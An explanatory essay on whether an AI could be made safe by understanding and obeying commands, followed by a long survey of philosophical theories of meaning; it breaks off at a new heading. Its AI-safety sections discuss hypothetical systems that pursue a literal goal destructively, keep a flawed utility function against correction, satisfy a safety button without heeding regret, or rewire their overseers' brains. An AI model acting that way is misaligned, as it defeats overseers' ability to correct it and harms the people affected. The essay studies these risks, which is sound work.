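# Getting an AI to Understand Commands, and Whether Meaning Is One Problem or Many

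## The plan to build an AI that understands us and then tell it what to do

One proposal for making a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to build a system that understands what people mean and then tell it, in ordinary language, what to do. The plan is attractive because nobody would have to write human values into a computer in advance. People direct each other this way all the time. Someone who shouts "get my mother out of the burning building" at a firefighter does not need to add that the mother should still be alive afterwards. If a machine could understand commands the way the firefighter does, its builders could give it much broader ones, such as "make people happy" or "satisfy our preferences", and leave the details to the machine.

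A command here is an utterance by which a speaker tries to get a hearer to bring something about. Critics of the plan doubt that anyone knows how to build an AI that understands us, and they also doubt that such an AI would do what the speaker wanted. In 2013, Rob Bensinger raised both doubts on the discussion forum LessWrong and suggested that "meaning in general" might be thousands of different problems with no common solution.

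### The burning building

The command comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the essay, the speaker is in a wheelchair outside the fire, with nobody in earshot and a device called an Outcome Pump in one pocket.

The Pump contains a small time machine. The user sets, for each possible outcome, the probability that the Pump will reset time if that outcome occurs, and events rerun until an outcome occurs without a reset. If an outcome o would ordinarily happen with probability p(o) and has reset probability r(o), the user ends up in o with a probability proportional to p(o) × (1 − r(o)). For example, a fair coin with a 99% reset on heads and a 1% reset on tails lands tails at odds of 99 to 1. To get as much as possible of something, the user makes the reset probability shrink as the amount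 grows.

The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the pattern-matching software pick out her body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air, which counts as a very good outcome by the measure the user entered.

Suppose the user tries again and rules out explosions. Now the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. She is out of the building, so the outcome satisfies the command, and a device that optimised only the literal wording would have no reason to bring her down the stairs instead. Yudkowsky's mock-legal version of the wish also has to exclude crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. Each exclusion rules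 out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The user cares about the mother's health as well as her life, whether the rescue terrifies her, the family dog, and what happens to a stranger who runs in to help. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to contain the whole of a human morality, because nobody can tell in advance which values a given plan will affect.

The Pump does have a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. The device gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button. That future passes the test because the safeguard detects only button presses, not the regret they were meant to signal.

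Yudkowsky added a note to the story in May 2024 because people had begun to cite it as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He points out that the story contains no AI. It is about how much information a goal must contain before it is safe to pursue at full power, not how much a clever system could work out about us. The Pump understands nothing, so an obvious next idea is to replace it with a system that understands us.

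### Utility functions, superintelligences and seeds

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for states the system is to favour. A system that maximises expected utility looks at each available action a, weighs the number for every outcome o by how probable the action makes it, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

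Suppose U is the mother's distance in metres from the building's centre. In an invented example, a careful rescue that always leaves her 50 metres away has an expected score of 50. An explosion that throws her 200 metres half the time, and otherwise leaves her at the centre, has an expected score of 100, so the system picks the explosion. Whether she survives doesn't affect the choice, because U doesn't include survival. Learning more makes the system's probabilities more accurate but doesn't change U.

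A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. Few writers in this debate expect programmers to write one directly. Most expect them to write a seed AI, a modest first version that goes on to improve itself or help build its successors. The programmers choose the seed's starting code, and whatever comes later develops from that code.

### Loosemore's objection

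By 2012 there were several examples similar to the burning building. Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. MIRI's introduction to the subject described a superintelligence that rewired human brains so that people were happiest sitting quietly in jars.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought these stories absurd. In an early article he wrote that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from a universal dopamine drip would also fail to understand most other subtle things about the world, including which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. Such a machine would never have become powerful. Bensinger quoted this passage and put the line of thought he meant to answer roughly as follows: an AI that can't understand "Be Friendly" is too dumb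 to harm anyone, and an AI that can understand it is easy to make obedient. ("Friendly", with a capital, was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity.)

Loosemore protested that he had never claimed that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He objected that the imagined AI is grossly incoherent in one domain and unfailingly brilliant in every other. It pursues human happiness by a means that every human is begging it not to use, yet it outwits people who try to shut it down. Loosemore said that if a system fails a test as easy as seeing that humans get some say in their own happiness, anyone who expects it to pass the hard ones owes an explanation.

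A year after Bensinger's post, Loosemore (2014) gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, tracing the incoherence to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that any intelligent system will know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short and use what it has found. In the scenario, the programmers tell the machine that the dopamine plan violently conflicts with what they intended, and that a design error is the likely cause. The scenario goes ahead only if the machine's answer amounts to "I don't care". The machine then acts as though its reasoning could not go wrong, even though it knows that it can. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction, and expects a system designed this way to notice the flaw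 and modify itself to remove it.

In later discussion, Loosemore gave a more everyday example. A gardening robot has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planner concludes with complete certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The robot knows what strawberries are for, can predict that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and can hear the cook shouting. He asks why anybody would call the robot superintelligent if it went ahead.

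Loosemore also proposed a remedy called checking code, a part of the program that compares the machine's motivation code with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011 and called it an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains than to fix its code. An instruction to "Do What I Mean" is also code, and programmers can get it wrong too. Loosemore found Yudkowsky's worry odd, because a machine that must ask before it acts would have to ask the programmers before rewiring them. In the longer version of the paper, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he answers that this could happen only in a machine that ranks efficiency above the check, and that a designer can rank efficiency lower. The Regret Button is a small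 case of the same dispute. Yudkowsky worries that any check has to measure something, and that a strong enough optimiser may satisfy the measurement without satisfying the person. Loosemore holds that a check people intended to govern the plan is part of the goal, and that a competent machine would treat it that way.

Behind this lies a disagreement about architecture. Loosemore thinks the frightening stories presuppose one kind of AI, with explicit goal statements and a utility function at its core, so that a single bad statement can ruin everything. He prefers designs in which a very large number of weak constraints pull on every decision at once, much as he supposes they do in a human brain. Nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, he noted, while about seven billion of the other kind were walking around. (The comparison helps him less than he suggests, since humans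 come with motives that evolution supplied, and a constraint-based machine would still need its constraints from somewhere.)

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, takes a related view in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, which can hurt individual people but do not threaten humanity as a whole.

Much depends on what the machine's goal was to begin with. One reader of Bensinger's post argued to Loosemore that the AI in these stories never had the goal of making humans happy. It had some other goal that produced the same behaviour while the machine was weak, and the dopamine drip serves that goal without contradiction. Loosemore replied that he was attacking stories whose premise is that the machine sincerely pursues human happiness. Given that premise, his charge of incoherence has real force. The reader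 answered that nobody can assume that premise, because getting the intended goal into the machine is the hard part.

### Bensinger's three routes and seven points

Bensinger grants that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but he denies that this knowledge ensures it would do what they meant. A system's model of the world can include facts about what people want, which help it predict what they will do, without those facts being part of its utility function. The general claim, which AI theorists call the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

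He compares the plan of instructing an AI with two alternatives to see what the plan would require. Here, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that helps explain an agent's choices.

- Route A: solve the problem of meaning in general, and program the AI to follow the real meaning of our instructions. Then instruct it to satisfy our preferences.
- Route B: solve the problem of preference in general, and program the AI to find out what humans prefer and satisfy that.
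- Route C: work out human preferences ourselves, and write them into the AI directly.

In the fire example, programmers on route C would have to specify that the mother's life, her health and the dog all matter, and how much each matters. On route B, they would write a procedure for discovering what matters to the speaker and how much, perhaps from the speaker's choices. On route A, they would write a procedure for working out what this speaker means by "get my mother out of the burning building", and trust that the result will account for her life, her health and the dog.

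One critic of Bensinger's post thought route A was the safest of the three. He argued that a formal specification with a single error can fail catastrophically, whereas a machine that takes orders in English would fail in milder ways, like an overprotective servant. Bensinger disagreed, arguing that a computer that interprets a sentence still ends up with a formal representation of it, built by the machine instead of the programmers. He also argued that once the AI has obeyed the instruction to find out what we value, route A becomes route B with an extra first stage where something can go wrong.

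He makes seven points against treating route A as a ready solution.

1. The programmers have to code the seed so that it understands them. They cannot just tell it to start understanding, because it may not be able to understand that sentence yet.
2. The problem of meaning in general may be ten thousand different problems. There may be no single algorithm that takes any brain state and returns its content (what the state is about or says), because brains may encode different types of content in very different ways.
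3. The problem of meaning may contain the problem of preference. To apply a human concept correctly in any situation that might come up, a system may first need a fairly detailed account of how human beliefs and values work, and then teaching it to understand "Be Friendly!" is at least as hard as making it Friendly.
4. Even if meaning is one problem and does not contain the other, it may be the harder of the two. Language could be more of a patchwork than value is, or vary more from person to person because it evolved recently, or depend more on culture.
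5. Even if meaning is the easier problem, it may still be extraordinarily difficult. No simple list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures what a human sentence means, and concepts are bodies of knowledge that need not be stable over time, sharply separate from one another or open to introspection.
6. Success on route B or C clearly yields a Friendly AI, and success on route A may not. The "do" in "do what you're told" leaves dangerous room, since a system that does not already understand and care about human values may misread the unspoken intentions behind a request, or give them no weight.
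7. Nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to write for its own first version.

Bensinger says that meaning is especially likely to break up into separate problems if it isn't a natural kind. A natural kind is a group whose members share an underlying nature, so that what is learned about some holds for the rest. Gold is the standard example, since a chemist who finds the melting point of one pure sample has found it for all of them. Philosophers disagree about what gives words and thoughts their content, and the answer determines whether those contents have anything like a shared nature.

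Points 2 to 5 are claims about meaning, namely that understanding may come in pieces, may require knowledge of values, and may be hard to build. These problems would remain even if the machine were perfectly obedient and only needed to grasp the order. Point 6 is chiefly about motivation, since the machine may know that the speaker wanted the mother alive and give that fact no weight in choosing a plan, though Bensinger also allows that it may simply misunderstand. Points 1 and 7 concern the order of construction. Point 1 is about meaning, because the seed cannot yet interpret what it hears. Point 7 is in principle about both meaning and motivation, but Bensinger applies it almost entirely to motivation.

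### Why the seed cannot get its first code from its successor

When the programmers tell the seed to "start understanding what I mean", the only thing that can interpret the sentence is the initial procedure they gave it for turning sentences into changes in its own behaviour. If that procedure already connects "understanding what I mean" with what the programmers had in mind, the seed had the ability before they gave the order. If it connects the phrase with something else, the seed will work on getting better at that instead. It might learn, for instance, to produce paraphrases that the programmers approve of. A correction ("no, really understand") has to pass through the same faulty procedure. Gradual improvement is still possible, and a seed that correctly interprets half of what it hears could perhaps use that half to learn the rest. But somebody has to code the first half, because the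 seed can't learn from an English sentence until it can interpret one.

Bensinger next considers instructing the seed AI to discard its starting values and become Friendly once it is smart enough to understand Friendliness. The system that carries out this order will be far cleverer than the seed that received it, but the programmers still have to write the order into the seed as code. That code needs a test for when the system is smart enough and a criterion for what counts as Friendliness, and the programmers have to write both from their own incomplete understanding. If the criterion is slightly off, the later system will skilfully modify itself towards the wrong thing.

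Bensinger agrees that the later system will notice the mistake, but noticing it won't make the system correct it. In the fire example, the seed's utility function is the mother's distance from the building. After many rounds of self-improvement, its successor can predict that the speaker would be horrified by the explosion and can explain why in detail, but this knowledge affects only its probabilities. When the successor evaluates a proposal to replace its utility function with one that counts her survival, it uses the utility function it already has. It rejects the proposal because caring about her survival would leave her less far from the building. It would adopt the better function only if something in the earlier code already favoured doing so.

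Asking the superintelligence for advice beforehand fails for the simpler reason that the superintelligence does not exist yet. The programmers need good first code to get a superintelligence whose advice they could trust, and by the time they have one, that code has already had its effect. Bensinger's critics sometimes speak of "the AI" as if the same machine were both clever enough to know what we mean and not yet programmed with its goals. He thinks most of the optimism about route A comes from treating these two stages as one.

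On his account, therefore, anyone who found the code that makes a system care about its programmers' real intentions, and keep caring through every rewrite, would already have solved the problem of Friendly AI. Route A might then work, but it would not have saved any labour.

Bensinger adds reasons to expect that a seed could arrive before anyone has that code. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it Friendly. Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, so short-sighted builders have a motive to supply it. It can also grow in small steps, and builders can test in the world at each step whether the machine has become more effective. They have no equally convenient test of its ethics. A seed needs only to be good at writing programs that write better programs, and he observes that good programmers are not usually exceptional moral philosophers.

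All of this assumes a hand-coded seed. Bensinger pictures programmers who write a utility function line by line and a young machine that knows only the English they have put into it. Developers build today's leading systems differently. A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Training automatically adjusts those values to improve the network's performance on examples. While the network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called an activation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage, and items with similar uses get similar lists. A language model learns a great deal of English before its developers train it to follow instructions, and people on both sides of the old argument now disagree about how many of the seven points still apply to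 such a model.

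## What would make meaning a single kind of thing

Bensinger worries that meaning may be more like jade than like gold, which is a natural kind. Jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition and crystal structure. Measuring the density of a piece of jadeite is therefore not a reliable way to learn about nephrite. People can still buy jade under one name, but a mineralogist who studies it is studying two different things.

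A shared property isn't enough to make a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of white things. Snow and chalk are both white, but studying snow doesn't help us understand chalk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts useful categories like "water" and "dog" with "things to take from one's home during a fire", such as a passport and photographs, which may have nothing else in common. "Things that mean something" might also be a category like this.

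Some philosophers want kinds to have sharp boundaries, as the chemical elements do. An atom with seventeen protons is chlorine, one with eighteen is argon, and nothing lies between them. Meaning probably wouldn't count as a kind by that standard. Richard Boyd has a less strict account, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs typically have four legs, fur and a bark. A dog can lack any of these and still be a dog, because shared descent and interbreeding explain why the properties usually occur together. They also explain why a vet can usually apply what she has learned from treating other dogs to a new one. For meaning to be a kind in Boyd's sense, states with content would have to share a cluster of properties, and some mechanism would have to keep those properties together.

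### One relation, one code, one learner

People who say that meaning is one problem could be making any of three claims:

- One relation: a single kind of fact makes every content what it is. Whatever makes a signal in a frog's brain about food also makes the word "mother" about mothers.
- One code: a brain or machine stores all its content in one format.
- One learner: one training procedure can acquire all of it.

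Bensinger conflates relation and code. His claim that brains may encode different types of content in very different ways is about codes, but whether meaning is a natural kind is mainly a question about the relation. Each of the three claims can be true even if the other two are false.

One way meaning could be a single kind of thing is for the same relation to give every sign its content. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when there is danger, and nearby beavers dive. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, and other bees fly out to the flowers. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that the same relation gives the splash, the dance, a road map and an English sentence their contents. Roughly, each has to correspond to something in the world for its users' responses to succeed in the usual way. But the formats differ. The place and time of the splash stand for the place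 and time of the danger, while the length and direction of the bee's run stand for the distance and direction of the nectar. Someone who had learned to read the dance would have to learn to read the road map from scratch. The skills aren't acquired in the same way either, since bees largely inherit their dance and people have to learn to read maps.

A computer disk stores everything in one code, as ones and zeros. Suppose it holds a temperature log, a guest list and a program. The log is about the weather because the air temperature caused the readings. The guest list is about certain people because somebody had them in mind while typing. The program specifies an action because of what the processor does with it. Each file is related to what it means in a different way, and no single procedure put all three on the disk.

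Suppose developers use the same procedure to train one neural network on photographs and another on chess positions. The two networks may still store what they learn in different formats, and what their states represent may be determined in different ways. Perhaps a state of the photograph network is about cats because cats activate it, while a state of the chess network is about a threat to the king because of the moves it leads to.

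Which kind of unity matters depends on the project. A decoder, which takes an internal state and returns a description of its content, would be much easier to build if there were one code. A programmer training a seed AI to understand English could get by with one learner, without knowing the relation or being able to read the code, roughly as parents do with children. Knowing the relation would mostly help with checking the result, since it would settle what counts as the seed understanding a word correctly.

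### Information, and the horse taken for a cow

Philosophers who look for the relation usually accept two constraints. Their account has to allow for error, because beliefs can be false, and it can't explain meaning in terms of something that already has meaning. Paul Grice, for example, explained what speakers mean in terms of the effects they intend to have on an audience, but intentions have content too, and he didn't explain that content.

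Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a stump indicate the tree's age, without anybody meaning anything by them. Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of indication. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions, P(C | R) = 1. This works for a thermometer or an eye in good light, but indication can't be wrong. Suppose cows regularly produce a certain state in someone's head, and on a dark night a horse produces it. We want to call that a mistake. But if horses can produce the state, then its occurrence never guaranteed a cow. At best it guaranteed either a cow or a horse on a dark night, and that is what was there. Any would-be error becomes part of the content. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

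Dretske first tried to explain how a mental state can be in error by appealing to learning. A teacher trains a student on cows in good light, and the state acquires the function of responding to cows. If a horse sets it off after that, the student has made an error. Fodor replied that a horse on a dark night would also have set the state off during the training, if one had come along, so we could just as well say that the student learned *cow or horse on a dark night*. The teacher meant *cow*, but Dretske can't appeal to that, because what someone means is the sort of fact he was supposed to explain.

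In 1986 Dretske turned to biological functions, and found a problem in some marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake by the bacteria if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same problem arises for people. Light from a chair reaches the eye before anyone sees the chair, so why does the resulting state represent a chair instead of a pattern of light? Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes can serve as the content. That seems to deny content to what animals perceive through inborn mechanisms, and he later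 appears to have dropped the requirement.

### Fodor's dependence between laws

Fodor's own solution is more ingenious. He noticed that horses cause "cow" thoughts only because cows do. If cows stopped producing the thought, nobody would have it on mistaking a horse for a cow. But if horses stopped producing it, cows would carry on as before. In the formulation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a mental symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

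1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about Xs would immediately break the others.

Fodor needs condition 3 because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. Condition 2 covers the horse, and also questions. Asking someone what kind of animal gives milk can make them think of a cow, but only because cows themselves can make them think of a cow.

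Jade is again a counterexample. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one mineral from causing a "jade" thought would have stopped the other too. The dependence runs in both directions, so the symbol can't mean either mineral. It can't mean jade in general either, because breaking the law for one mineral would break the law for jade. Microelectrodes raise a different problem. A well-placed electrode could presumably trigger the neurons that carry a "cow" thought whether or not cows ever do, in which case condition 2 fails for nearly every symbol in the head.

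Critics also ask why horses' ability to cause "cow" thoughts should depend on cows' ability to cause them. A "cow" thought is some pattern of neurochemical activity, which various natural causes should be able to produce independently. The obvious answer is that the symbol means *cow* and people confuse horses with cows. Fodor can't give that answer, because he is using the dependence to explain why the symbol means *cow*.

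### Functions, and the frog that snaps at pellets

A frog shoots its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including a pellet that somebody flicks past it. Millikan and Karen Neander both explain the content of the frog's visual state by its evolutionary history, but they disagree about what that content is.

Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal. One system produces it, and another, which catches prey, consumes it. She asks which correspondence between signal and world explains why ancestral frogs benefited from acting on such signals. They benefited when there was food, so on her account the signal means that there is frog food here now, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the same method to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, and he thinks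 these responses fix the calls as being about leopards, eagles and snakes.

Neander looks at how the signal arises. On her account, a perceptual state represents C if natural selection favoured the visual system for producing that state in response to C. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured that response. The state means something like *small, dark, moving thing*, and the frog is right about the pellet. It can still be wrong about other things, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own leg. To explain why the state isn't about light on the retina, Neander adds that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object.

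Each theory faces standard objections. Critics say that on Millikan's theory the frog should represent *food that is not infected, with no crow about*, because an infected fly or a nearby crow would also have spoiled the ancestral frog's meal. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state, B, in response to red. The mutants enjoy B, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory B means that there are no snorf here, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them to get near a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, *red*, because B is a response to red. But she offers the theory only for perception, and it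 wouldn't explain a thought about tomorrow, which can't be a response to tomorrow.

History also matters for Bensinger's way of stating the problem. Donald Davidson imagined that a freak collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the usual versions of these theories his brain states have no functions and no content, even though he would behave just as Davidson does. Many people think this refutes the theories. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false, much as someone in 1700 might have wrongly thought that there could be water without H2O. If they are right, no algorithm can determine content from a brain state alone, because Davidson and Swampman are in the same brain state but only Davidson's has content. The algorithm would also need the brain's history.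 So there might be one relation behind all content and still be no algorithm of the kind Bensinger describes.

### Inferential role, and "and"

None of this helps much with the word "and", which doesn't name anything that could cause a thought. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended a different approach, on which a mental state gets its content from its role in reasoning. Someone who means *and* by a word will infer both "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and will infer the combined claim from the two separate ones. These inferences seem to be all there is to know about the meaning of "and".

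Even here the rule needs some restriction. Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk", whose rules let anyone infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q". With those two steps, anyone can infer "the moon is cheese" from "snow is white". The rules for "tonk" are as definite as the rules for "and", but they don't seem to give it a coherent meaning.

The standard counterexample for ordinary words comes from Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes exactly like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", but Putnam thinks they were talking about different stuff. If so, the inferences don't settle what "water" refers to. Harman extended the role to include perception and action, so that a thinker's dealings with the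 actual liquid count. Block kept the role inside the head and combined it with a separate account of reference, so his theory has two relations from the start.

It is also unclear which inferences determine a word's meaning. If all of them do, then two people who disagree about whether cows can swim mean different things by "cow", and it's hard to see how they could be disagreeing. If only some do, there is no general agreement on which ones.

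### Whether the failures follow the type of content

Every theory fails somewhere, but many of the failures have nothing to do with the type of content, so they don't show that content has several bases. The horse, the bacteria, the frog and the two sorts of jade all concern the detection of ordinary things nearby, which is what causal and biological theories are best suited to. These cases suggest that nobody has yet found the right relation even for perception. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to settle what the frog represents, and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more favorable, saying that Millikan's theory and Neander's can both give the frog a definite content, though their answers conflict.

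Failures that do depend on the type of content are better evidence for Bensinger. The addition function is an abstract object and has never caused anyone to think "+". Fodor can perhaps handle unicorns, because there could be a law connecting the property of being a unicorn with "unicorn" thoughts even if unicorns don't exist. But astronomers once believed in a planet called Vulcan, and there are no laws about one particular planet that doesn't exist. Self-referential thoughts are another case, since "This thought is false" can't get its content by causing itself.

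Defenders of a single relation have two main replies. One is that the relation covers only simple symbols, from which the mind builds everything else. A thought about a unicorn would then combine *horse* and *horn* in a certain way. Papineau thinks desires get their content from the effects that natural selection or learning has favoured them for producing, and he could say something similar about them. Nobody has ever benefited from burying a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, but someone could build the desire to do so out of familiar parts. This reply is promising for unicorns and phones, but less so for "and" and "not", since those are among the means of putting thoughts together.

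The other reply is that the causal rule was only meant as a sufficient condition. Dretske and Fodor wrote that a symbol means X *if* the right causal facts hold, which left room for other symbols to get their meaning some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that inferential role might take over for logic and mathematics, but observes that the same move looks ad hoc for nonexistent things, which aren't abstract. Either way, meaning would still be two relations, because some contents would have one sufficient condition and others would have a different one.

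Robert Rupert openly restricted his Best Test Theory by type of content, applying it only to mental terms for natural kinds. The theory says that each term refers to the kind that most reliably triggers it. If a creature has a certain thought in four of six meetings with one kind of animal, all three meetings with a second, and one of four meetings with a third, the thought is about the second, even though the first triggered it more often. A child who has heard "What animal goes oink?" more often than she has recognised a pig is a problem for the theory. Even a perfect version would cover "gold" and "pig" but not "and", "tomorrow" or "harm".

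### Hopes for a single medium

Fodor believed that thinking is computation over physical symbols in the head, a "language of thought", and that words in English or Japanese get their meanings from it. If he is right, all thought uses one code, and at least the simple symbols are all related to what they mean in the same way. His view doesn't provide a single learner, though, because he argued that people don't learn their simplest concepts.

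In the same period, computer scientists were hoping for a single code they could put into machines. In *A Revised Design for an Understanding Machine*, Quillian (1962) was trying to get computers to translate. A machine that has to decide whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place for money could look for nearby words like "loan", "salary" and "bribery". These words share a reference to money, but nothing in their spelling or grammar. Quillian wanted a medium in which that shared element would always appear in the same form, as carbon is always "C" in a chemical formula. The representation of "murder" would contain the representation of "death", even though the word "murder" contains nothing of the word "death".

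Quillian proposed that all human meaning consists of measurements on mental standards. A swimmer who notices that the pool is 68 degrees compares it with a standard, and so does a spectator who notices that the swimmer's stroke is awkward, though the spectator's standard is vaguer. Quillian expected that elaborate combinations of readings on a few basic standards could express everything.

If the programmer may add a new standard for every new meaning, then any meaning is a measurement, including "here's a Van Gogh", and Quillian admits that some of these cases will be trivial. His substantive claim is that a few standards are enough, but he didn't prove it. Even a proof would have given him only a single code for meanings, without the relation that connects a meaning to what it is about. His mental standards pick things out by resembling them, but a photograph of Judy resembles her identical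 twin Trudy just as well. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* is a more recent attempt at unity. It treats a word's meaning as mental content that matches across minds, even when they store it differently, so it doesn't require a common code. The argument starts from the fact that children learn words from a handful of examples. If a child's visual input is n bits, there are 2^(2^n) ways to sort all possible inputs into yes and no, and picking out one of them takes 2^n yes-or-no examples. With 3 bits, that is 256 ways and 8 examples. With a million bits, the number of examples vastly exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Since children need so few, there can't be many candidates for what a word might mean.

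One of the post's two authors tested whether two minds could agree on such candidates by running a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run sorted the flowers into groups. Knowing a flower's group in one run reduced the uncertainty about its group in the other from about 1.57 bits to 0.22, so the groups largely matched. This was an easy test, because both runs used the same program and the same four measurements. The authors say that groups like these are nowhere near rich enough for most everyday words.

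### Whether words refer at all

All of these projects assume that words, or at least thoughts, attach to things. Noam Chomsky and Pietroski doubt that words do. In Pietroski, in *Meanings, Concepts, and Natural Kinds*, the slogan is that words don't refer, people do. France is hexagonal and France is a republic, but nobody concludes that there is a hexagonal republic. One can deface a book and plagiarise a book, and only the first requires a marker pen. On his view "book" is a single word that gives access to a family of related concepts, in this case the physical object and the text. ("Bank" is different, because there two separate words happen to sound alike.)

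Even "water", philosophers' favourite example, works this way. Chomsky imagines dipping a tea bag into a cup of tap water, which makes it a cup of tea. A second cup is filled from a tap whose reservoir contains tea, which the water company added as a purifier. That cup holds water with an impurity, though a chemist might be unable to tell the two apart. Pietroski adds that tea is about 99.7% H2O, while the water from his own well is less than 99.4%. He grants Putnam that people can use "water" to talk about a chemical kind, but they can also use it for whatever comes out of taps and flows in rivers, and the word alone doesn't settle which they mean.

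These examples are hard to reconcile with a theory on which each word stands for one thing or kind. But Pietroski allows that many *concepts* are tied to things in the world, so a single relation might still hold between concepts and what they are about. Even then, an AI that had learned what each of the speaker's concepts was about would still have to work out which one the speaker was using a word to express.

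### Several relations with one explanatory role

Nicholas Shea thinks the search for one relation should end. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), he recommended starting from successful models in psychology and neuroscience and asking what gives the states in each model their content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he develops this approach through case studies and calls it varitel semantics.

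On this view, a system needs a task before it can have content. It has to produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in varied conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to changes in light just about does. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning or by having helped the system survive, though Shea allows design as an alternative. Finally, the system has to produce the outcome through internal parts that stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit. Shea is a pluralist about this relation. It may be a correlation, as between a signal and the prey it detects, or a structural match, as in a rat's internal map, where links between brain cells mirror the layout of the places those cells stand for. There may be other such relations.

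Frances Egan likes the pluralism but thinks Shea has shown less than he believes. In her view, his theory yields a definite content only by relying on what is useful to the scientist giving the explanation. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a set of replies that shares the book's title, Shea (2019) also takes her to be charging that his theory leaves content with no role in explanation. Egan is happy with that conclusion. She thinks cognitive science can explain what a mechanism does by the function it computes and the setting in which it computes it. She regards the further claim that the mechanism represents edges or food as a helpful gloss. A scientist studying the frog's eye may prefer *small, dark, moving thing*, someone studying its diet may prefer *food*, and there is no further fact for them to disagree about.

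If Egan is right, the output of a decoder for such states would have to depend on who was asking. It's unclear how far this extends, because she and Shea mostly discuss states that no person is aware of, such as the early stages of vision. Even if the content of a frog's visual cell is a gloss, the content of a woman's shout that her mother is in the building may not be.

The best reply to pluralism draws on Shea's own theory. Even if correlation fixes some contents and structural match fixes others, both kinds of content can have the same explanatory role, because accurate representation helps explain why the system succeeds and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Shea's account, robust outcomes, stabilising processes and exploitable relations usually occur together in nature. If they occur together for a reason, content could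 be a natural kind in Boyd's sense, even though it involves several relations.

Some critics object that Shea's conditions are so weak that they let in systems with no real representations, and others that the boundary he draws doesn't matter for explanation. Even if his account survives these objections, the unity it gives meaning is rather abstract. The wings of birds, bats and beetles differ in almost every part, but they all generate lift. An engineer who understands lift knows something about all three, though not how to repair a feather. Similarly, someone who has worked out how correlations give a frog's visual cells their content has reason to expect that errors in a rat's map will explain its wrong turns, but still has to find out how to read the map.

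## Concepts and how they reach new cases

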